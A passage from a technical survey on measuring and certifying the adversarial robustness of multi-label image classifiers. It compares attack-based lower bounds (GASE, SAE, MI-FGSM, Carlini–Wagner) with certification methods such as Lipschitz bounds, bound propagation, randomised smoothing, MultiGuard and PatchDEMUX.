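For the $L_2$ norm, the maximum equals the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors $-\nabla h_j(x)/h_j(x)$. In the three-label example, these vectors are $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$. The longest sum uses all three and equals $(-1.8, -1.6)$, so $\phi(x) \approx 2.41$.

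Yang and colleagues search for the longest sum greedily, adding whichever vector lengthens it most and stopping when none does. This can also fail. In the example with 16 labels on a line, the vectors are $1.11$ for label 1 and $-1$ for each of the others. The greedy method takes label 1, finds that adding any other vector shortens the sum, and returns 1.11, when the correct answer is 15.

To validate SAE, the paper compares it with GASE on five versions of a classifier for each of three datasets. The versions differ only in how strongly the classifier's weights are constrained. The table shows average scores, with the GASE budget in brackets.

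| Dataset | Measure | None | Weakest | Weak | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | GASE (0.5) | 13.5 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| | SAE | 31.5 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| VOC2012 | GASE (10) | 10.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| | SAE | 157.6 | 127.3 | 77.6 | 69.1 | 61.0 |
| Planet | GASE (2) | 13.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| | SAE | 267.1 | 221.5 | 186.3 | 158.2 | 102.0 |

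The two measures rank the five versions identically on every dataset. Yang and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 1 and a p-value of 0, but a p-value of 0 is impossible with five items. There are $5! = 120$ possible orders, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1/120, or about 0.008. The two-sided p-value, which also counts a perfectly reversed order, is 0.017. The usual approximation for the p-value gives 0 whenever the correlation is exactly 1, regardless of the number of items.

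A perfect match on three datasets is unlikely to be luck, but because only one setting varies, any two measures that fall steadily as the constraint gets stronger will agree perfectly, even if they have little else in common. Comparing classifiers with different architectures would be a harder test. The sizes of the changes also don't match well. On VOC2012, the last step cuts the GASE count by 42% but SAE by only 12%.

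A single number also can't capture how attackability varies with the budget. Suppose one classifier has a label at distance 0.01 from its boundary and no other label within reach. Its SAE score is about 100. Another has 16 labels whose boundaries coincide at distance 0.5, for a score of $16 \times 2 = 32$. The first has the higher score, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can flip only one of its labels, compared with all 16 of the second's. SAE is useful for quickly screening similar models, but it doesn't bound the number of flips.

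### Other multi-label attacks

Most multi-label attacks start from a fixed list of labels to flip. Song and colleagues do this mainly by adapting two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Their Carlini–Wagner version minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for each label that doesn't yet have the value the attacker wants. Their DeepFool version replaces each score with a linear approximation and solves the resulting equations repeatedly. When they tried to flip all 20 labels on VOC images, the DeepFool version flipped fewer than 2 on average. The Carlini–Wagner version flipped about 9 on VOC2007 and 19 on VOC2012, with perturbations half the size.

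A third approach, MLA-LP, uses linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attack approximates each label's loss as a linear function of the perturbation, then finds the smallest $L_\infty$ change that would take every label to the required side of its threshold. The solution is exact for this approximation, but the network can behave quite differently once the input has moved.

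According to *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024), when an attacker wants to flip some labels and leave the others alone, attacking only the target labels often changes other predictions as well, while adding a term to hold the others fixed produces gradients that point in opposite directions. An attacker who just wants as many errors as possible can drop that term.

Van Thiel tries to flip as many labels as possible within an $L_\infty$ budget, which is nearly the same problem that GASE addresses. Van Thiel starts from MI-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated steps of equal size in every pixel and carries some momentum from one step to the next. When MI-FGSM targets all the labels at once, it wastes much of a small budget. On one COCO image, it left 14 of 80 labels with confidences between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold.

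Van Thiel offers two remedies, CLASS and SLAM. CLASS picks a subset of labels to attack based on their confidence and how they respond to each other. The best subset contains about 1.7 times as many labels as will flip. SLAM attacks every label but changes the loss to give labels near the threshold more weight when the budget is small.

For one COCO classifier at a budget of 0.001, CLASS raised the average number of flips from 4.3 to 10.0, the 131% improvement that van Thiel highlights. But that perturbation is only about a quarter of one pixel level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it. At 0.006, or 1.5 levels, the gain for the same classifier was 6%. SLAM's best result is more relevant in practice. With a budget of nearly three pixel levels, SLAM raised the average from 7.1 to 11.5 on a NUS-WIDE classifier. Van Thiel tested neither method against GASE, so it isn't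 clear which would find more flips.

Several papers restrict the attacker's freedom or information. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) studies single perturbations that work across many images. *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks* (2025) adapts attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. Most of these attacks could hide every label on more than 60% of images for one classifier and more than 30% for another, but were much less effective at reversing every label. In *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* (2025), the attacker sees only which labels the classifier assigns, and can still hide a chosen label. Perturbations from any of these papers give valid lower bounds if they fit the budget, but an assessor with full access to the model should be able to find better ones.

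### Signs of a weak attack

If an attack reaches a higher count with more steps, more restarts or a different loss, the earlier count was too low. These changes test different parts of the search. In the three-label example, when GASE starts from label 2, the targeted attack already finds the best perturbation for the labels it is given, so more steps would change nothing, but a restart might choose a better label. Three independent runs would all start from label 2 only 4% of the time. In the example with 16 labels on a line, restarts help only if GASE sometimes picks a label that doesn't have the lowest ratio. The assessor should keep the highest count from the restarts at each input, because averaging them would let bad runs lower the count.

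The number of steps in an attack can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues tried to make classifiers assign as many labels as possible. Against one VOC2007 classifier, a single step of 0.3 in each pixel produced at least two labels on only 0.9% of images. An attack with 40 steps of 0.002, which can change each pixel by at most 0.08 in total, produced all 20 labels on 98.9% of images.

Limiting the search to save time has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues repeated their creepware experiments with a Carlini–Wagner attack instead of PGD and describe the results as evidence that their analysis doesn't depend on the attack. But the new attack flipped fewer labels for the most heavily defended classifiers. They attribute this to the limits they placed on its search to reduce running time, so the lower count doesn't mean those classifiers are more robust.

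The choice of loss matters because a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) points out that many standard attacks on single-label classifiers maximise cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. In its example, the attack lowers that probability to 30%, for a loss of 1.20, but fails because no other class is above 21%. An input with 40% on the correct class and 45% on another would have a lower loss, 0.92, but would be misclassified. *JMA* (2025) notes that raising the probability of a target class is the best strategy for single-label classifiers but not in general for multi-label ones.

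If the number of flipped labels falls as the budget grows, that is also a sign of a weak attack, since the true worst case never falls. On one of van Thiel's NUS-WIDE classifiers, MI-FGSM flipped an average of 69.2 labels at a budget of 0.086 but only 65.0 at 0.144. The assessor can remove such a drop by keeping the best perturbation found at any budget up to the current one.

In Van Thiel's comparison with older attacks on a COCO classifier, the linear-programming attack flipped 12 labels with perturbations averaging 0.044, while MI-FGSM flipped 46.5 at the same size. But MI-FGSM flipped only 40.8 when the budget was 0.99, which is enough to turn almost any image into any other. The Carlini–Wagner attack flipped 76.6 of the 80 labels with perturbations averaging 0.32, so MI-FGSM missed at least 35 labels that could be flipped at the largest budget.

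No single attack is always the strongest. Liu and colleagues attacked two classifiers of the same design, one trained on VOC2007 and the other on VOC2012. On the first, the Carlini–Wagner attack made the classifier assign all 20 labels to 44.8% of images, compared with 1.4% for MI-FGSM. On the second, Carlini–Wagner did so for 42.2% of images and MI-FGSM for 97.3%. The attacks had unequal budgets, so these figures don't compare the methods fairly, but an assessor who had chosen one of them in advance could have badly misjudged one of the classifiers.

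Other test images can be used to check an attack without any optimisation. If a test image $x'$ lies within the budget of $x$, the attacker can replace $x$ with $x'$, so $C^*(x)$ is at least the number of labels on which the classifier's output for $x'$ differs from the true labels of $x$. An attack that finds fewer wrong labels underestimates $C^*(x)$. At small budgets there is usually no such image, and when an attack's count stops rising, the count may be exact or the search may keep getting stuck in the same place.

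## Certifying that the output cannot change

An attack that works on one input proves that $C^*(x)$ is at least some number. A certificate proves that it is at most some number $B$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_j(x+r) \ne y_j\big] \le B \quad \text{for every } r \text{ with } \|r\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The proof must cover every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attack has tried. The bound $B = m$ is always valid but useless, so the aim is to prove a smaller one. A certificate can also bound the change count $F(x)$, and the initial errors $e(x)$ can be used to convert one kind of bound into the other.

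Averaging $B$ over a test set gives an upper bound on the empirical risk. If $B$ averaged 4 wrong labels over the 193 creepware test apps, the true risk would be at most 5.4 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

### One label at a time

For a linear score, comparing the budget with the distance to the boundary already gives a certificate, since no perturbation of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ changes the score by more than $\varepsilon\|w_j\|$. Label $j$ is safe, meaning that it can't flip, if

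$$\frac{|h_j(x)|}{\|w_j\|} > \varepsilon.$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the sum of the absolute weights replaces $\|w_j\|$. For label 3 in the three-label example, this sum is 1.4, which gives the flipping size of 0.714 found earlier.

The number of unsafe labels is an upper bound on $F(x)$. Adding the number of safe labels that were wrong before the perturbation gives an upper bound on $C^*(x)$, because those labels stay wrong. If no label is unsafe, the output can't change.

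### Lipschitz constants

The same argument works for a neural network if a Lipschitz constant replaces $\|w_j\|$. A score $h_j$ has Lipschitz constant $L_j$ if moving the input by any distance changes the score by at most $L_j$ times that distance. Label $j$ is then safe if $|h_j(x)| > L_j\varepsilon$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 systematic review, states the corresponding result for classifiers that assign a single label, where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

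The gradient at $x$ is not enough to certify a label, because the gradient may be larger nearby. Take the score $h(x) = 1 - 10\max(x - 0.5,\, 0)$ at $x = 0$. The gradient there is 0, so the ratio that GASE uses would be infinite, yet moving the input to 0.6 brings the score to 0. The Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere, is 10, so the label is certified safe for budgets below 0.1. This bound is valid but six times smaller than the true threshold of 0.6.

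Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard. The product of the layers' constants is a simple upper bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles $x_1$ and halves $x_2$, and the next halves $x_1$ and doubles $x_2$. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. The certified distance is then a quarter of what the exact constant would give, and this gap can grow with every layer.

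*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly all standard feed-forward networks are Lipschitz, with attention layers as an exception. For certification, the constant must also be known, and the resulting certificates must be large enough to be useful. Once the constant is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the network.

Some researchers therefore design networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds one from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and other operations that never increase them. It scales to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large single-label image collection. At an $L_2$ budget of 1, it raises the share of images certified as correct by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind.

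### Bound propagation

Another approach tracks the range of values that each unit of the network can take. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, describe the simplest version, interval bound propagation. It encloses all permitted inputs in a box, computes an interval for every unit in the first layer, and then computes each later layer's intervals from those of the layer before. In the multi-label case, a label's prediction cannot change if the interval for its score doesn't contain 0.

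Intervals don't record how units depend on each other. For example, a network might take an input $x$ between 0 and 1, compute $a = \max(x+1,\, 0)$ and $b = \max(x,\, 0)$, and output the score $a - b - 0.5$. The score is always 0.5. Interval propagation bounds $a$ between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1, which bounds the score only between −0.5 and 1.5, so it can't certify the label. Using the formulas $a = x + 1$ and $b = x$ instead would cancel the $x$ and give exactly 0.5.

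Stronger verifiers do keep such formulas, bounding each unit from above and below by linear functions of the input. This is exact for a ReLU unit that stays on one side of zero, but approximate for one that can cross it. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the output can change, branch and bound picks one of these crossing units, splits the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it isn't, and recomputes the bounds in each. With enough splits, the method gives an exact answer for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with each unit it splits.

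A verifier that uses only a box around the $L_2$ ball can fail to certify a label that cannot flip within the ball. In the three-label example, no label can flip at an $L_2$ budget of 0.9. The box, however, allows both coordinates to fall by 0.9, which would lower label 3's score to −0.26, so the verifier can't certify that label. Training for one norm may also not help with another. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained a network for certificates at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and could certify only 6.0% of images at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. A network trained for the $L_2$ budget had no certified images under $L_\infty$.

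### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares these tools on shared hardware. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent.

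In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck settled 3,108. Both shares are high, but they depend on which problems the organisers accepted and how large the networks are.

One of the 2026 benchmarks gives a better idea of what certificates can achieve. Its designer trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

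| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

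A CIFAR-10 classifier trained for certificates at 8/255 labels only 57% of unperturbed images correctly. CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller than the 299-by-299 images discussed earlier, with 3,072 numbers each compared with 268,203.

The proofs rely on software, which can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, did so 94 times. To catch such errors, one benchmark includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find.

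Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a score proved slightly positive may come out negative on a particular machine. An assessor can guard against this by requiring each score to exceed zero by a small margin.

### Why adding up unsafe labels overstates the damage

Like the sum of per-label risks, the number of unsafe labels includes flips that the attacker can't make together. With a budget of 1.1, all three labels in the three-label example are unsafe, so $B = 3$, but the true worst case is 2. Improving the individual checks can't close this gap, because they are already exact for linear scores.

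A joint bound has to consider the scores together. Put the weight vectors into a matrix $W$, one per row. Its spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so a perturbation $r$ changes the list of scores by a vector no longer than $\|W\|\,\|r\|$. Making $k$ labels wrong requires $k$ of the scores to change by at least their margins. If $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_m$ are the margins in increasing order, with 0 for any label that is already wrong, then

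$$\|r\| \ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_k^2}}{\|W\|}.$$

In the example, $W$ has rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and its spectral norm is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. Causing three errors takes a perturbation of size at least $\sqrt{3}/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.22$, so with a budget of 1.1, at most two labels can be wrong. This upper bound of two matches the exact answer.

The bound can be looser than this. It allows one error once the budget reaches 0.71, although the individual checks rule out any error below 1, so the assessor should use both. The bound also depends on the scale of each score. Multiplying label 1's score by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but makes $\|W\|$ about seven times larger, and the bound then allows all three errors at a budget of 1.1. Dividing each score by the length of its weight vector first avoids this.

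For a network, a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores replaces $\|W\|$. Suppose this constant is 1, the perturbation budget is 1, and there are 16 labels, each with a margin of 0.5. No label can be certified individually, but $k$ errors need a perturbation of size at least $0.5\sqrt{k}$, so at most four can occur together.

Checking pairs of labels can give a tighter bound. If a perturbation makes a set of labels wrong, it makes every pair in that set wrong. We can therefore draw a point for each label and join two points unless a certificate shows that those two labels can't both be wrong. The number of wrong labels can't exceed the size of the largest group in which every two points are joined. In the three-label example with a budget of 1.3, labels 1 and 2 are not joined, so at most two labels can be wrong. The spectral bound allows three.

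For 16 labels, this takes 120 pair checks as well as the 16 individual ones. The result can still be too pessimistic. If three labels have scores of 1 and weight vectors of length 1, pointing 120° apart, a perturbation of size 2 can make any two of them wrong, but no perturbation of any size can make all three wrong, because their scores always add up to 3.

### Collective certificates

Researchers have studied the same problem for other classifiers with many outputs. In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first appeared in 2021), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues certify networks that classify every node of a graph, such as every paper in a citation network. Their "collective certificate" is a bound on how many of these predictions can change at once.

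Their method uses the fact that each output depends on only part of the input. Suppose one output depends only on the left half of an image and another only on the right, and each is individually certified to stay the same when up to three pixels change. An attacker who can change six pixels could flip either output, but flipping both would take at least eight changes, four in each half, so at least one output must stay the same.

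When many regions overlap, finding the attacker's best way to divide the budget requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Schuchardt and colleagues relax it to an ordinary linear program, which is faster to solve and still gives a valid bound. On the Citeseer citation network, the average number of attribute deletions they could certify against rose from 7 to 352.

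Such gains depend on locality. If every output depends on the whole input, the method is no better than counting unsafe outputs. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*. A typical certificate for one output is a radius that treats every direction alike. A perturbation that uses the full budget $\varepsilon$ lies outside every radius smaller than $\varepsilon$, so these certificates cannot rule out that it flips all the corresponding outputs.

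They therefore use certificates that give each input coordinate its own weight. In the three-label example, label 1 can flip only if $r_1^2 \ge 1$, and label 2 only if $r_2^2 \ge 1$. Flipping both requires a perturbation with a squared size of at least 2, but a budget of 1.1 allows only $1.1^2 = 1.21$. These two certificates alone therefore prove that at least one of the two labels does not flip.

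This approach is a poor fit for a label like "person" in an ordinary multi-label classifier, because the person can be anywhere in the photograph. The labels may still depend on different features, but weights on individual pixels can't easily represent that.

### Randomised smoothing

For large networks, changing the classifier is often easier than analysing it. Randomised smoothing takes any base classifier and runs it on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added. The smoothed classifier assigns a label if the base classifier assigns it to more than half of the noisy copies.

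Small perturbations can't change the vote much, because the noisy copies of $x$ and of $x + r$ are spread over largely the same region. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer for a label. After any perturbation of $L_2$ size up to $\varepsilon$, this probability is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

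where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The answer keeps its majority as long as $\varepsilon < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 certifies 1.16.

More noise can increase the certified radius, but it also makes the base classifier less accurate, so $p$ may fall. For a linear score with a weight vector of length 1 and a margin of 1, the two effects cancel, and the certified radius is 1 for every $\sigma$.

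Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a network, so the assessor estimates a lower bound from samples. The bound can fail if the sample is unrepresentative. With several labels, the assessor usually divides the permitted failure probability among them. If 20 labels share a failure probability of 0.001, each gets 0.00005. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies agree on a label, the lower bound on $p$ is then only 0.990, which limits the certified radius to 1.17 when $\sigma = 0.5$. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit to 1.86 but takes a hundred times as much computation.

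Smoothing each label this way again gives just one radius per label, so certifying the labels jointly gains nothing. Schuchardt and colleagues (2022) avoid this by adding less noise to the parts of the input that matter most for a given output and more elsewhere. They tested the method on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a photograph. The individual certificates reached an $L_2$ budget of at most 0.45, and combining them extended this to 1.15. However, the method needed 15 different noise patterns, and ordinary smoothing did better over most of the range when given the same total number of samples.

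### MultiGuard

Jia and colleagues designed MultiGuard for multi-label classifiers that return a fixed number of labels. The base classifier predicts the $k'$ highest-scoring labels for each noisy copy of an image, and the smoothed classifier returns the $k$ labels predicted most often. If the image has $d$ true labels, the certificate guarantees that at least $e$ of them are among the $k$ returned under any perturbation with $L_2$ norm at most $R$.

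The proof starts from a failure, in which fewer than $e$ true labels remain in the top $k$. At least $k - e + 1$ false labels must then be in the top $k$, so the $e$-th most probable true label can't have a higher probability than the $(k-e+1)$-th most probable false label. To rule this out, it is enough to show that the lowest possible probability of that true label exceeds the highest possible probability of that false label.

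The gain over earlier work comes from bounding groups of labels together. Suppose $k' = 1$, $k = 3$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.5$. An image has two true labels, and the classifier names each on at least 40% of noisy copies. The three strongest false labels have probabilities of at most 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. When each true label is bounded alone, an attacker could lower its probability to 0.105. The second and third false labels have a combined probability of at most 0.08, which an attacker could raise to 0.343, so the weaker of the two could reach half of that, or 0.171. Since 0.105 is below 0.171, neither true label is certain to stay in the top three.

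Together, though, the two true labels account for at least 80% of the copies, because each copy names only one label. An attacker can't reduce this total below 0.437, so at least one of the two keeps a probability of 0.218 or more. This is above 0.171, which certifies $e = 1$. The certificate guarantees that the attacker can't remove both true labels, but it doesn't identify which one survives.

Jia and colleagues compared MultiGuard with the method in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019), which certifies one label at a time. Its radius for a single label is the largest that can be certified from the label probabilities alone. They used 500 images from VOC2007, which has 20 labels, and the same settings as in the example above, with 1,000 noisy copies per image.

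| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label at a time (2019) | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |
| MultiGuard without the group bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |

Certified precision is $e/k$ and certified recall is $e/d$, each averaged over the images. The last row shows that the group bounds account for all of the improvement.

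These figures can be turned into a bound on the number of wrong labels. At most $d - e$ true labels are missing from the output, and at most $k - e$ of the returned labels are false, so

$$C^*(x) \ \le\ (d - e) + (k - e) \ =\ d + k - 2e.$$

A precision of 31.3% with $k = 3$ means that $e$ averages 0.94. The paper gives an average of 2.5 objects per image, but several objects can share a label, and the F1 scores imply roughly 1.4 distinct labels per image. The bound is therefore about $1.4 + 3 - 1.9 = 2.5$ wrong labels per image, compared with 2.9 for the 2019 method.

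A classifier that never assigns any label would average only 1.4 wrong labels per image on this dataset, at every budget. Much of MultiGuard's total comes from always returning three labels, which forces about 1.6 errors per image even without an attack. The certificate is more informative as a guarantee for a system that returns a fixed-length list anyway than as a bound on attackability.

The budget is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 evenly over a 299-by-299 colour image can change each value by about 0.001, which is about a quarter of the step between adjacent levels in an 8-bit file.

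### PatchDEMUX

In PatchDEMUX, Jacob and colleagues defend against an attacker who can put anything inside one small patch of the image. They treat each label as a separate yes-or-no problem and apply an existing single-label defence to each. They use PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. It certifies a label if the base classifier gets that label right under every mask and every pair of masks.

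The number of labels that fail this test is an upper bound on the number of errors. A label without a certificate counts as missed if it applies and as falsely added if it doesn't. As before, the bound can be too high, this time because the sum allows the patch to be in several places at once.

The tighter version records the patch locations at which each label is vulnerable. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and a person. A patch in the bottom left corner might make the classifier miss the dog and the bicycle, and one at the top might make it miss the person or add a false "cat" label.

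| Label | Patch at bottom left | Patch at top |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Bicycle | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Person | Safe | Vulnerable |
| Cat (false) | Safe | Vulnerable |
| **Possible errors** | **2** | **2** |

None of the four labels is certified individually, so counting uncertified labels gives 4 possible errors, but one patch can cause at most 2. Jacob and colleagues apply this reasoning to missed labels and false labels separately. For an attackability figure, the assessor should add both kinds of error at each location before taking the maximum. Adding the separate maxima here, 2 missed labels and 1 false one, gives 3 errors, more than any single patch can cause.

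The PatchDEMUX evaluation used about 41,000 images from COCO with 80 labels, and a patch covering up to about 2% of the image. On the 384-by-384 images, that is a square with sides of about 54 pixels. Without an attack, average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 91.1% for the undefended classifier and 85.3% with the defence. The certified average precision was 41.8%, and using patch locations raised it to 44.9%. With a patch covering 32% of the image, it fell close to zero.

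Average precision combines results from many thresholds, and each threshold defines a different classifier. A deployed system uses only one of them. If the certified recall at that threshold is $\rho$ and the certified precision is $\pi$, the maximum number of wrong labels, divided by the number of true labels in the test set, is

$$(1 - \rho) + \rho\left(\frac{1}{\pi} - 1\right).$$

The first term counts missed labels and the second counts false ones. Without the location refinement, the published figures give:

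| Certified recall | Certified precision | Maximum wrong labels per true label |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.4% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 0.98 |
| 75% | 22.7% | 2.81 |

A classifier that assigns no labels scores 1 on this measure. The threshold with 50% recall barely improves on that score, and the one with 75% recall is much worse. An operator who needs to find most of the true labels must therefore accept a bound that allows many false ones.

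### What each certificate covers

The methods differ in the classifier they certify as well as in the attacks they cover.

| Method | Classifier | Perturbations | Guarantee at one input | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin check | Linear | Chosen norm, up to $\varepsilon$ | Which labels can't flip | Certain |
| Lipschitz bound | Network with a known constant | Norm used for the constant | Which labels can't flip, or how many can | Certain |
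| Bound propagation | The network itself | Usually $L_\infty$ | The property given to the verifier | Certain, barring bugs and rounding |
| Localised smoothing | Smoothed, many outputs | $L_p$ norms | Minimum number of unchanged outputs | High probability |
| MultiGuard | Smoothed, returns $k$ labels | $L_2$, up to $R$ | At least $e$ true labels are returned | 99.9% |
| PatchDEMUX | Base classifier plus masking | One patch of limited size | Limits on missed and false labels | Certain |

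MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX certify only predictions made with the noise or the masks. An operator who deploys the base classifier without them has no guarantee, even if every test image has a certificate.

MultiGuard's 99.9% confidence level applies to each image separately. Over 500 images, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5. This hardly affects the mean, but it matters for a claim that all 500 certificates are correct. The guarantee also refers to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system uses a finite number. The 2019 paper addresses this with a prediction procedure that returns no answer when the vote is too close.

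Certification tools have advanced since these multi-label methods appeared, but mostly on other problems. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026 tests how many labels of a multi-label classifier can flip. The closest one checks whether at least one of a small object detector's bounding boxes still identifies the right object after the perturbation.

An assessor could still use existing verifiers for the multi-label question, because the competition's specification language can combine conditions with "and" and "or". To prove that no more than four of 16 labels can be wrong, the assessor would list every set of five labels and use the verifier to show that no perturbation makes all five labels in any set wrong. There are 4,368 such sets, each with its own conditions on the same network.

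## Comparing certified and empirical results

Let $A(x)$ be the largest number of wrong labels that an attack has produced at $x$ within the budget, and $B(x)$ the largest number that a certificate allows. Then

$$A(x) \le C^*(x) \le B(x).$$

In the three-label example with an $L_2$ budget of 1.1, the true maximum number of errors, $C^*$, is 2. A greedy attack that starts with label 2 finds only one error, so $A = 1$, while certifying each label separately gives $B = 3$. Restarting the attack from label 1 raises $A$ to 2, and the spectral-norm bound lowers $B$ to 2. The bounds are now equal, which proves that $C^* = 2$.

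The same ordering holds for averages over a test set. Suppose the attacks on the 193 creepware test apps average 3 wrong labels and the certificates average 6. The risk on those apps is then between 3 and 6. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk over all legal apps is between 1.4 and 7.6 with 95% confidence. Testing more apps would bring these limits closer to 3 and 6, but narrowing the gap between 3 and 6 requires a better attack or proof.

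The assessor can use the per-app results to decide which apps to examine further. If the bounds already agree on 150 of the apps, the other 43 must have gaps of about 13 labels each, and extra computing time should go to those.

### Reading the outcome at one input

Choose a number $k$ and ask whether an attacker can make at least $k$ labels wrong. There are four possible outcomes.

| Attack produces $k$ errors | Certificate rules out $k$ errors | Conclusion |
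|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $k$ errors are possible |
| No | Yes | $k$ errors are impossible |
| No | No | Undecided |
| Yes | Yes | At least one result is wrong |

The unlucky attack and the separate certificates leave the example undecided for both $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, even though two errors are possible and three are not. A failed attack therefore does not prove safety, nor does a failed certificate prove that an attack exists.

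*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that any verifier with loose bounds undercounts robust inputs, and that the count can also drop if the developers trained the network against one kind of bound and the assessor checks it with another.

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "robust accuracy" came to mean accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps. This measure counts every undecided input as robust, while certified accuracy counts every undecided input as a failure. Both are valid bounds on the true robust accuracy, but they are guaranteed to equal it only when no inputs are undecided.

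The assessor can use the last row of the table to check their own work. If an attack causes more errors than a certificate allows for the same classifier, norm and budget, either the attack has exceeded its budget or the certificate is false.

### How attacks miss errors

Most attacks follow gradients, which can be useless even when a damaging perturbation is close by. For example, a label with score $h(x) = 0.3 - \mathrm{round}(x)$ scores 0.3 at $x = 0$ and −0.7 once $x$ passes 0.5, but the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jumps. A gradient attack starting at $x = 0$ with a budget of 1 has no direction to step in. GASE would divide the margin by zero and rank this label as the hardest to flip.

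Researchers call this problem gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, relied on it. They devised attacks to get past these defences. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry later broke thirteen more defences dating from 2018 to 2020.

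*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, stochastic gradients come from randomness inside the classifier, and vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. An attacker can often get around shattered gradients by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and stochastic gradients by averaging over many random draws.

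*Keep It Real* (2025) still finds this problem when testing defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, holds up well against attacks that use its own gradients but fails against attacks that use substitute gradients or none. A different compression model, designed to produce realistic images, stays robust under all the attacks, so good results under a gradient attack can reflect real robustness. Even against that model, substitute gradients sometimes work better than the model's own at a budget of 16/255.

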